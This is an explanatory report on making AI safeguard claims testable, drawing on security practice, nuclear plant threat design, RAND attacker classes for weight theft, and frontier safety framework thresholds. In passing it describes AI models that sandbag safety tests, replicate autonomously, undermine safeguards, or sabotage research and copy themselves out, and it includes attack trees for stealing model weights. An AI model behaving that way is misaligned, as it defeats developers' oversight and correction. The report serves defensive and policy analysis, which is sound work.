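# Designing testable AI safeguards against vaguely specified threats

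## What makes a threat vague, and why does that prevent testing?

AI developers use safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. Examples include a filter that blocks certain requests and an identity check before someone gets an account. Regulators, customers and developers want to know whether these measures work. For some dangers, finding out is laborious but routine. Other dangers, such as "superhuman persuasion" and "autonomous replication", have been named but barely defined, and testers cannot begin because nobody has told them what the safeguard should stop.

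Suppose a developer claims that "our safeguards prevent superhuman persuasion", and a tester gets the model to write messages that change a third of their readers' minds about a tax. The developer can reply that a good human campaigner does as well, so nothing superhuman happened. If the tester then shows that the model beats ten professional campaigners, the developer can reply that none of them was the best alive, that opinions about a tax are easily changed, and that the claim was about persuasion that matters. The developer could be honest throughout, since every reply fits the original claim. If no test finds superhuman persuasion, a critic who insists that the safeguards are failing can likewise say that it must be happening where nobody looked.

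*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that a break-in shows that a computer system is insecure, but no number of years without one shows that it is secure. Nor can anyone refute a prediction that a break-in will happen unless it gives a date. Herley had used a six-letter, lower-case password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not refute the claim that someone will guess it. This reasoning assumes that people can recognise a bad outcome. Where they cannot, as with superhuman persuasion, every claim about outcomes is unfalsifiable.

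Machine learning researchers had the same problem with defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to make a model misread them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that without a stated attacker, such defences are "often either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". They are trivially falsifiable if the attacker has no limits, because such an attacker can tamper with the model itself, which defeats any defence of this kind. The persuasion claim has both faults, since it can be read so generously that nothing would refute it, or so literally that a thief who copies the model and removes its safeguards would refute it.

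### Effectiveness is a relation

A safeguard can only be effective against a particular actor taking a particular route towards a particular harm, compared with what that actor could have done anyway. A threat model is a written account of who or what could cause a harm, by which route, with which resources, and how bad it would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment of twelve companies' policies, quotes one developer's promise to map actors, attack pathways, the abilities a model would need and the types of harm. That list is nearly complete, but it omits the comparison with what the actor could have done anyway.

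The comparison matters because most of the worry about misuse concerns uplift, the increase in an actor's chance of causing harm that is due to access to an AI system. For a given actor, route, harm and period of time:

uplift = P(harm, with the AI system) − P(harm, with the baseline)

Suppose an amateur succeeds at some harmful task 10% of the time with only a search engine, 30% with an unprotected model, and 14% with the safeguards switched on. The safeguards have reduced uplift from 20 percentage points to 4. These figures depend on who the amateur is and what counts as success, and all three success rates may change if the actor is a professional instead. If a claim doesn't specify the actor, evaluators can't measure these figures.

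### Five sources of vagueness

Companies' published thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities often don't specify the attacker. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) take one such ability, automated attacks on well-defended targets, and ask whether the user is a novice or an expert. A test with novices can clear a model that would be dangerous if an expert used it. There may also be no attacker. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish accidental failures from attacks, since a robot can lose track of an obstacle and drive into it without anyone intending harm.

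A threat can also be vague because it refers to an open-ended ability, and "superhuman" is the standard example. The word has a definite meaning in chess, where players have ratings and there is a champion to beat, but there are no such ratings for sabotage. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, found a similar gap in Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the ones laboratories use for dangerous organisms, which stop at four. But Anthropic's levels continued to a level "N" with no upper bound, and a developer cannot build a safeguard to match a level that has not yet been defined.

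A threat can specify a clear actor and a clear harm but leave open how the actor would cause the harm. Someone who wants to cause a blackout might ask a model for attack code, or for an email that tricks an engineer into giving up a password. A filter that catches the code would not catch the email. The claim "We prevent AI-enabled blackouts" covers both routes and any that nobody has thought of, but a test covers only the routes on the tester's list.

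Defining catastrophic harm is harder than it seems. The developer xAI counts more than 100 deaths from certain kinds of attack as catastrophic, according to Jackson and colleagues. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that the British government's register of national risks sets the threshold at more than 1,000. A cyber attack on infrastructure that killed 500 people would therefore be catastrophic by xAI's threshold but, going by deaths alone, not by the register's. Either threshold can be used in a test, but a promise to prevent "catastrophic harm" can't be tested if it sets no threshold.

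Of the details that a vague threat omits, readers are least likely to notice that the baseline is missing. In the earlier example, an amateur succeeds 10% of the time with a search engine and 30% with the unprotected model. If a rival company then releases a model that anyone can download, and the same amateur succeeds 28% of the time with it, the unprotected model still gives 20 points of uplift over the search engine but only 2 over the rival's model. Measured against the rival's model, the same safeguards have almost nothing left to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include most of the large American developers, reports that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial risk assessments, while Microsoft compared its models with whatever tools were currently available. A moving baseline is attractive because blocking what anyone can get elsewhere achieves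 little. But it also permits what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds a little risk to the one before, no single step looks alarming, and the total keeps growing.

### Vague is not the same as uncertain

A threat is vague when its terms are unclear, and uncertain when its terms are clear but its probability is unknown. People often confuse the two, partly because they respond to both by saying "we don't know".

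One way to tell a vague threat from an uncertain one is to imagine that every test anyone could want has been run. The threat is vague if two honest people could still disagree about whether the safeguard worked, and only uncertain if the results would settle the question. For example, 100 attempts would be enough to check the claim "A novice with this model will get a fraudulent email past this company's filter at least once in 100 attempts." No number of attempts would settle whether "This model gives significant assistance to fraudsters," because people could still disagree about what counts as significant.

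A threat can be precisely specified and still be very uncertain. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. The test is too small, so the tester needs a bigger one or one that searches for failures directly. A threat can also be unlikely without being vague. The Frontier Model Forum counts a risk as credible if there is a believable path to the harm, even when the harm is unlikely.

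Vagueness and uncertainty need to be distinguished because they have different remedies. More evidence reduces uncertainty but not vagueness, which someone has to resolve by deciding what the words mean. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a model will "significantly assist" fraudsters at 5% and another puts it at 60%. They may disagree about the model. Or one may be thinking of doubling the fraudsters' income and the other of correcting their spelling, in which case the average of their answers doesn't estimate the probability of either outcome.

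Jackson and colleagues want developers to replace yes-or-no thresholds with probabilities, and propose estimating them with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables in which new evidence about one variable changes the estimates for the others. Probabilities are a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but they don't resolve vagueness. For example, one of the paper's illustrative variables is the quality of an AI-written attack tool, with "expert-level" as a possible value, and the probability of that value is meaningless until someone defines "expert-level". The method addresses this vagueness in an earlier step, by breaking each threshold into measurable parts.

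Anyone can check whether a system meets a written list of security goals, but as Herley points out, a system can meet every goal and still suffer the bad outcome because the attacker did something that was not on the list. The standard mathematical threat model for adversarial examples has this problem, since it lets the attacker change an image only by a small measured amount. Carlini and colleagues call it highly limited and a poor match for real threats. They still support using it because a defence that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail in the world too, even though one that withstands them may fail against a realistic attacker. A specific test is therefore better at exposing bad safeguards than at certifying good ones, but it is still a great improvement on a claim that cannot be tested.

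### How developers came to write threats down

A developer can use a threat model to work out what an AI model would have to be able to do before the threat became serious. That level of ability is a capability threshold, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. A red team of people or software then tries to defeat the safeguards so that the developer can measure and repair their weaknesses. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the red team might be contractors, employees or outside users, who try to get a fixed set of harmful requests past the safeguards. The risk that remains after this testing and repair is the residual risk.

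To persuade others that the residual risk is low enough, the developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting. The idea comes from older branches of engineering. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* requires that someone be able to evaluate whether each claim in such an argument is true. The claim that a safeguard "prevents superhuman persuasion" does not meet this requirement.

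A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tracks and what it will do as its models become more capable. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first such policy to September 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published one by the end of that year.

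Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the past failure rates of components, whereas AI developers have to prepare for abilities that no model has shown yet. The Frontier Model Forum argues that "if-then" commitments suit this problem. Under such a commitment, a company applies stronger safeguards if a model crosses a threshold, which keeps it from paying for them years too early or starting to build them too late.

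In May 2024, a summit in Seoul turned the practice of a few companies into something like an industry norm. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Samsung and Zhipu, promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. One requirement bears directly on vagueness: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

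Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. By then the commitments were no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and describe their thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice calls for measurable risk tiers from signatories.

Publishing the frameworks has not made the threats specific. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Nearly all of them cover biological risks, but GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether a safeguard against those risks is effective.

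Some of this vagueness is deliberate. In a passage of its framework that METR reproduces, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they leave room for different models and contexts while the science is young. This seems a fair reason to use a loose threshold for triggering further study, since a company that investigates too readily wastes some staff time. It doesn't justify a loose standard for showing that a safeguard works, because the company whose claim is being tested would get to interpret the standard.

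### Three claims rewritten

The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, suggests in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* that a developer start from a rule it already has. The developer changes "Users are not allowed to" do something to "safeguards must prevent users from" doing it, then adds which actors it has in mind and what it is assuming. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists typical safety claims and the material a reader would need in order to check each one. For a claim of "low risk to critical infrastructure", it finds that the method is usually vague and the testers all work for the developer.

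The table covers three claims of this kind. The numbers are invented, and a developer would have to justify its own. The biological test measures performance on harmless stand-in tasks, so even a good result would not show how well those tasks represent the real danger.

| Vague claim | Testable version | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "Users cannot use our model for malicious cyber attacks." | Twenty computer science graduates with no security experience each get an ordinary account, a search engine and 40 hours to break into ten simulated company networks. On average they enter at most one more network than twenty similar graduates who have only the search engine. | An average difference of more than one network |
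| "Our model gives no meaningful uplift towards biological weapons." | Sixty people with one year of university biology spend two weeks on harmless planning tasks that biosecurity experts chose as stand-ins. Half have the safeguarded model and a search engine, half only the search engine. The first group's mean score is less than 5 points higher, out of 100. | A gap of 5 points or more |
| "Our model poses low risk to critical infrastructure." | The model assists the operator of a simulated water-treatment plant for 1,000 shifts, with no attacker present. Its safeguards let through no more unsafe chlorine commands than the plant's existing software, which lets through two in the same shifts. | Three or more unsafe commands |

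## How does security practice turn an open-ended threat into a test?

Each rewritten claim in the table specifies an actor and a route, which someone had to choose. Security engineers make such choices routinely, because "someone might attack us" is as open-ended as any threat in AI. They first list the ways an attack could happen. Then they decide how strong an attacker the defence must withstand, which is harder because they can't set that limit by analysis alone.

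### Listing what could go wrong

An analyst starts with the assets, meaning whatever is worth stealing, altering or disabling. For an AI developer, the obvious asset is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies against foreign states, adds three more: the research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data going into the model, which an attacker could poison, and the model's outputs, which an attacker could use to train an imitation.

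The attacks that matter depend on the asset being protected. Weights can run to terabytes, so Thiergart and colleagues propose physically limiting how fast data can leave the enclosure that holds them. If the limit were one gigabyte a day, copying out two terabytes of weights through that link would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, regardless of the thief's skill. An engineer can check the limit by measuring the link. But the limit doesn't protect a training trick that one researcher can simply explain to another. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 routes by which such know-how could leak. Most also apply to weights, but six are new, including drawing secrets out in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

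Next the analyst marks the trust boundaries, where people, data or commands pass from a less trusted zone into a more trusted one. At nuclear sites these boundaries are physical. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes three nested zones, with tighter access rules for each inner zone. Thiergart and colleagues propose something similar for AI, with the weights kept in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection.

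STRIDE is a checklist for finding threats at these boundaries. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it at Microsoft in 1999, and the letters stand for six kinds of attack. At the boundary between a researcher's laptop and the servers that hold the weights, the questions are whether someone could pose as the researcher (spoofing), alter the weights (tampering), copy them and later deny it because no log exists (repudiation), read them without permission (information disclosure), crash the servers (denial of service), or turn an ordinary account into an administrator's (elevation of privilege). Each question suggests a test. But the questions don't specify the attacker, and if the attacker is a large intelligence service, the answer to most of them is probably yes.

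STRIDE helps engineers imagine attacks, whereas ATT&CK, a catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, records what attackers did in real break-ins. It sorts their methods by purpose, such as getting in, gaining privileges or taking data out. A red team can replay the methods of a known criminal group, and the defender can count how many set off an alarm. A companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems. Zhang (2026) objects in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that catalogues of this kind describe past attacks, while a developer about to release a new model has to think about people who haven't acted yet.

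They also miss attacks that nobody detected. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, faced this problem when it compiled 38 ways of stealing weights for its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A list built only from public cases would therefore make the strongest attackers look weaker than they are. So RAND also included an attack if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several vouched for cases they could not disclose. This makes the list more complete, but readers have to take part of it on trust, and it still omits attacks the experts haven't thought of.

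### An attack tree for stolen weights

A developer with a list of 38 attacks still needs a way to compare them before deciding which safeguard to buy. An attack tree, a method the security researcher Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, provides one. The analyst puts the attacker's goal at the top and the routes to it below, each broken into steps. If a route requires all its steps, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one route is enough to reach the goal, the analyst calculates the probability that at least one succeeds.

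The tree below shows two ways a model's weights could be stolen, with invented probabilities for a single year. The safeguard being considered is two-person approval, which stops an employee from copying the weights unless a colleague agrees.

| Route | Steps the thief needs | Chance without approval | Chance with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intrusion | Get into the company network (0.3), reach the weight servers (0.5), copy the weights out unnoticed (0.4) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
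| Insider copying | An employee decides to steal (0.05), then copies the weights (0.6, or 0.1 with approval) | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| At least one route | | 0.088 | 0.065 |

The first total is 1 − (1 − 0.06) × (1 − 0.03) = 0.088. The second uses the same formula with 0.005 in place of 0.03.

Two-person approval cuts the risk of insider theft by 83%, but the total chance that someone steals the weights falls only from 8.8% to 6.5% because the outside route remains. Even a perfect safeguard against insiders would leave 6%. Halving the probability of the last step of the outside route, from 0.4 to 0.2, would do slightly better, bringing the total down to 5.9% without any change to the insider route. A company that announced an 83% reduction in insider theft would be telling the truth but would give a poor idea of how safe its weights were.

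The tree also splits one big question into smaller ones, some of which a tester can answer. A red team that starts with access to the weight servers can try to copy out a decoy file, and the developer can count how often it succeeds undetected. But a red team can't measure the 5% chance that an employee decides to steal, so that number remains a judgement.

The calculation assumes independence in two places. One is between the two routes, where the assumption can cause only a small error. The chance that at least one route succeeds must lie between 6%, the larger of their individual chances, and 9%, the sum of the two, regardless of how the routes are related.

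Within a route, the assumption can cause a large error. Suppose that half of the outside attackers are strong and half are weak. The strong ones have chances of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 at the three steps, and the weak ones have 0.1 at each. Averaged over both groups, the chances match those in the table: 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. But the strong attackers complete the route 31.5% of the time and the weak ones 0.1% of the time, so the true average is 15.8%, while multiplying the average chances gives 6%. Multiplication underestimates the result because five out of six attackers who get past the first step are strong, and strong attackers are better at the remaining steps too. To avoid this error, the analyst can base the estimate for each step on only those attackers who have completed the previous one, or can specify the attacker's strength before estimating any of the chances.

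Safeguards can also overlap. The table assumes that an outside intruder gets around the approval process, perhaps through a flaw in the software. An intruder who has to pose as an employee would need a colleague's approval too. If that halved the intruder's chance of completing the last step, the total would fall to 3.5%, and two-person approval would look much more worthwhile. The developer can't learn from the tree which assumption is right, but the effect on the total shows that it is worth finding out.

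### The attacker that American nuclear plants must withstand

In American nuclear regulation, the government decides how strong an attacker a site's defences must defeat, and describes that attacker in a design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, has had one in its regulations since 1979 and requires plants to defend against it with "high assurance".

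The public version is in *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It describes attackers who have military training, know which equipment to destroy and are willing to kill or be killed. They may come in one group or several, through one entrance or many. They carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers, and may arrive by land or water or send in a vehicle bomb. Someone inside the plant may help them passively, by passing on information, or actively, by disabling alarms or joining the fight.

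This is far more specific than "terrorists", but the public text gives no number of attackers and describes the digital threat only as "A cyber attack". The NRC puts the details in guidance that it shares with plants and withholds from the public. The people who design and test the defences therefore have a specific threat to work from, but everybody else has to trust that the secret numbers are sensible. AI developers have a similar problem, since a detailed account of the attack they fear most might help an attacker.

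Specifying the attacker also divides responsibility. The NRC decides what a plant must be able to defeat, and the plant works out how in a security plan for its own site, which the NRC reviews and approves. The plant has failed if it loses to an attacker within the description, but if it loses to a much larger force, the fault lies with whoever set the limit or with the government that was supposed to handle anything above it. A separate regulation explicitly exempts reactor owners from having to protect against attacks by enemies of the United States.

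Excluding stronger attackers from a regulation does not remove the danger they pose. A more recent NRC rule, reprinted by CustomsMobile, refers to responding to threats "up to and including the design-basis threat", so a site could fully meet that standard and still fall to a slightly larger force. The limit can also change. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for a tougher enemy, and its *Design Basis Threat* rule later made similar requirements general. Congress had told the commission to consider twelve factors, including large coordinated teams and attacks from the air. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the revised threat covered attacks by land, by water and over the internet, but not by air. The NRC had decided that this particular duty did not include defeating aircraft, which did not make plants safe from them.

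The NRC then tests the defences with mock assaults, which it calls force-on-force exercises. It inspects each site every three years, normally with two exercises, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. Inspectors first walk the site, study the guards' positions and play out attacks on a model of the plant. With help from serving members of the military's Special Operations Command, they look for weak points and write attack scenarios to exploit them. A mock enemy then carries out the scenarios with simulated weapons against a team of the plant's guards, while a second team continues to protect the plant.

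The attackers win by "destroying" a complete target set, which is a minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably lead to serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. In attack-tree terms, a target set is a path on which the attacker must complete every step. The target set gives the exercise a definite end, which the goal "protect the plant" would not. The NRC rates an exercise as marginal if the guards stop the attackers after they have destroyed some of the target set but not all of it. It rates an exercise as ineffective if the plant fails to show that it can carry out its approved strategy, and as indeterminate if a problem, such as a breakdown in running the exercise, spoils the result.

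In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises in 18 inspections. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. Bad weather and a government shutdown cancelled three more. Between 2018 and 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

A few failures are reassuring in one respect, since a test that nobody ever fails may be too easy. But two failures in 33 doesn't mean that a real attack would succeed 6% of the time. The inspectors aim at weak points, which makes the exercise harder than an average attack, but the plant knows that an attack is coming because it has to field two guard forces that day. The exercises also don't test defenses against attackers above the limit. The formal consequences of failing are mild. Every ineffective exercise in those eight years led to a "Green" finding, the lowest of four grades of seriousness.

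Mock assaults also test only part of a plant's security. In 2025 the NRC's inspections of power plants produced 61 security findings, of which 41 concerned cyber security, where the public description of the threat is three words long. The NRC expects the number of cyber findings to fall as the plants' cyber programmes mature.

The scheme is about to become less independent. After the inspection cycle that ends in 2028, the NRC plans to stop running the exercises itself and instead observe one exercise run by each plant. Even if the written description of the attacker stays the same, the plant would have more say in how that attacker behaves during the exercise, and it has an interest in the result.

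### Attacker classes for AI developers

No regulator specifies which attacker AI developers should defend against. RAND has come closest to providing a common scale, sorting attacks on computer systems into five classes by the resources behind them. The table follows the definitions in RAND's 2024 report, as reproduced by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attacker |
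|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicate, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored group |
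| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operation by a leading state |

Each class has a matching security level. For instance, a developer at Security Level 3 can probably stop OC3 attackers. To assign protections to levels, RAND asked experts to score how feasible each of the 38 attacks was for each class, from 1 to 5. It generally put a protection at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the attack it stops. Eight of the attacks were infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so a developer that worries only about criminals can ignore them.

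RAND scored a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary protections, but a developer may face many operations. If each has a 6% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 46% chance of producing at least one theft. RAND defines Security Level 4 as likely to thwart "most" OC4 operations, and estimates that the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 of these a year. A company could therefore meet Level 4 and still expect to lose its weights eventually if enough of those operations targeted it.

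Insiders are hard to place on a scale that ranks attackers by money and headcount. A senior researcher with a grudge has almost no budget but can already reach the weights. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a crime syndicate. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company aiming for Level 2 would therefore delete the insider branch from its attack tree. RAND's Level 3 protections include having more than one person approve sensitive interactions with the weights.

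A security claim is much easier to check if it names a class of attacker than if it lists good practices. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the company's April 2025 safety policy, argues that nobody can judge a company's security from principles such as "multi-factor authentication". The review asks companies to state which attackers they do and do not plan to withstand, and to report that competent red teams tried a particular attack and failed.

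A tester could apply the class definitions almost literally. To check a claim of Level 3, a company could hire ten experienced professionals for several months, give them up to $1 million and see whether they reach the weights. RAND's requirements for that level are similar, and include an elite outside team, substantial funding, access to the company's designs and code, and tests of insider threats. This method wouldn't work at Level 5, because nobody can hire 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, or reproduce the access a state has built up over decades, to test one company. Although the Level 5 attacker is well specified, the evidence has to come from weaker red teams and from arguments about the design.

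Designers can still work towards such a target. Thiergart and colleagues start from the OC5 attacker and derive requirements for buildings, chips and staff vetting, including two-person approval for critical operations on the most sensitive models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes further and sketches a whole facility at that level, with one-way data links. But Thiergart and colleagues also list the threat of an AI model that sabotages research or copies itself out. The scale was not built for such an attacker, and a budget and a headcount don't describe it very well. They treat it as a kind of insider and expect many of the same defences to help, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

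RAND says that its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it acknowledges the trade-off behind them. Companies that define their own requirements can reach very different ideas of good security, while companies that all follow one list may focus on it and neglect their own weak points. The NRC avoids some of both problems by specifying the attacker and leaving the defence to the site. This works because the NRC can also inspect the site and punish failures. A separate RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries lists clear requirements, verification, enforcement and capable institutions as the four foundations of such a regime. Of these, the attacker classes help only with the requirements.

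### Profiling attackers before an open release

Attacker classes suit the theft of weights, where the thief has to beat the developer's security. When a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the concern is misuse. The developer can't monitor users, repair a safeguard or take the model back, so it has to anticipate misusers before release. Zhang proposes a standard form for doing this, focused on cyber attacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

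The form has six attributes. Technical sophistication is skill with AI itself, from typing prompts to altering a model's weights. Prior domain knowledge is what the attacker already knows about a field such as microbiology. Organisational capacity ranges from a lone actor to an institution of more than 100 people. Operational infrastructure is the equipment and facilities the attacker already has, and financial capacity is what the attacker could still buy. Time horizon ranges from under a day to more than six months. Infrastructure has four tiers and the others have five, so the form can describe 12,500 different attackers.

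Zhang bases the tiers for money and time on past cases. The lower money tiers are well supported by a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than about $50,000. There is much less evidence about expensive operations. The time tiers combine data on how long terrorists planned before an attack with data on how long hackers stayed inside a network before anyone noticed. As Zhang acknowledges, these are different phases of an operation, so the tiers are rough guides.

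Specifying an attacker's money and time lets a developer decide how many attempts a test should allow, which affects what the results mean. Suppose a model completes a harmful task in 5% of independent attempts. An attacker who can make five attempts has a 23% chance of at least one success, and an attacker who can make a hundred has a 99% chance. A report that the model "usually fails" would be accurate for the first attacker but would dangerously understate the risk from the second.

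The attacker's other attributes also affect the test. If the attacker can retrain a model, a test that uses only clever prompts will understate the danger. If the attacker is a trained biologist, the tester should supply the steps a biologist could do unaided. Otherwise the model may fail at something the attacker never needed help with. If the attackers are a group that divides up its work, the test needs several participants over several sessions. The results of uplift studies also depend on whom they recruit.

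Zhang illustrates this with two attackers who might both count as "moderately capable" under a looser policy. One is a radicalised microbiology researcher, working alone with a university laboratory, several months and almost no money. The other is a gang of five criminals with more money and more skill with AI, but only a few days and little knowledge of their target. The researcher already has the facts and might want help with planning, so Zhang suggests long planning tasks with expert participants. The gang lacks the facts, so a test should measure whether the model speeds up research on a target. This difference would be hard to express on RAND's single scale, where each class can do everything the classes below it can.

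The form is not yet precise enough for two people to fill it in the same way. Zhang says that the researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces, which matches the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but scores the researcher one tier higher, among people who run their own models. The criminals rent their infrastructure, but Zhang puts them in the tier for attackers who own it. If the form's inventor can make these mistakes, developers will too, and some will have a reason to make mistakes that favor them. With 12,500 attacker profiles to choose from, a developer could also test its model first and then pick a profile that the model did not help. Zhang proposes a remedy from medicine and economics, where researchers register their plans before a trial begins. Developers would commit to a profile before running the evaluation, and a public registry would record the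 date.

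## Are the thresholds in frontier safety frameworks specific enough to check?

At the Seoul summit, sixteen AI companies accepted that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. To check this, an outsider has to know what the threshold means and what the company must do once a model reaches it. Current frameworks are fairly specific about which capabilities would cross a threshold, but much vaguer about how good the safeguards must then be.

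### Which dangers get a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria. The danger must be plausible, meaning someone can identify a causal path to the harm. It must be measurable, meaning OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track it. It must be severe, which OpenAI defines as capable of killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused the same harm at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

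OpenAI found that biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI self-improvement met all five criteria, and calls them Tracked Categories. It studies five other dangers as Research Categories, without setting thresholds for them. These are long-range autonomy (carrying out a long plan without human direction), sandbagging (performing differently on safety tests than in real use), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

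The harder a danger is to test, the less OpenAI has promised to do about it. This follows from requiring that a danger be measurable, which is reasonable because a threshold that nobody can measure would never trigger anything. For autonomous replication, the only response OpenAI lists is to convert the danger into a Tracked Category. Nuclear weapons are on the research list partly because nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting, a reason unrelated to how many people they could kill. Persuasion is on neither list, and OpenAI handles it through its usage rules. Long-range autonomy is better covered, because if a model reaches a threshold in any Tracked Category, OpenAI may require a report on its safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions.

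*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cohere, a Canadian developer, dismisses the risk of self-replicating AI because studies of that risk lack mature methods and clear threat models. This describes much of the research fairly, but it is a poor reason to expect no harm. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing its criteria, but criticize it for not explaining which of them the excluded dangers fail.

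### How two companies word the same danger

OpenAI has two levels of threshold. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk, and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a single list of thresholds. The table paraphrases both companies' thresholds for the dangers that are easiest to compare.

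| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives "meaningful" help to a novice with basic technical training, compared with the tools of 2021 | "Significantly" helps people with, for instance, a science degree to make and use a weapon that could be catastrophic |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat with no human involvement | Replaces the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, compared with a world that has only the AI of 2023 |
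| Cyber attacks | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | No separate threshold |
| AI research | Critical: is a "superhuman" research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or doubles the pace of AI progress |

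Several of these entries include an actor, a harm and a baseline, which makes them much more specific than "autonomous replication". The baselines are also fixed at a point in the past, which guards against the gradual increase in risk that a moving baseline would allow.

Loose words still make the thresholds hard to check. OpenAI's research threshold uses the word "superhuman", but it also offers a measurable alternative, which is a step like the one from its o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time and sustained for several months. Someone with access to the company's records could check that, but only after the acceleration had gone on for months, and OpenAI itself calls this a lagging indicator. OpenAI offers no measurable alternative for "meaningful" help. It sets pass marks in advance for its automated tests, but a score above the mark only indicates that a model may have reached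 the threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then applies what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" to all the evidence, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation.

Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. At Critical, it also needs them during development, and must halt further development until it has specified a Critical standard of protection. OpenAI promises to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but sets it separately for each deployment. Although the fixed baseline keeps competitors from affecting the risk threshold, they can still affect the safeguards. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than that developer and judges that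 overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise.

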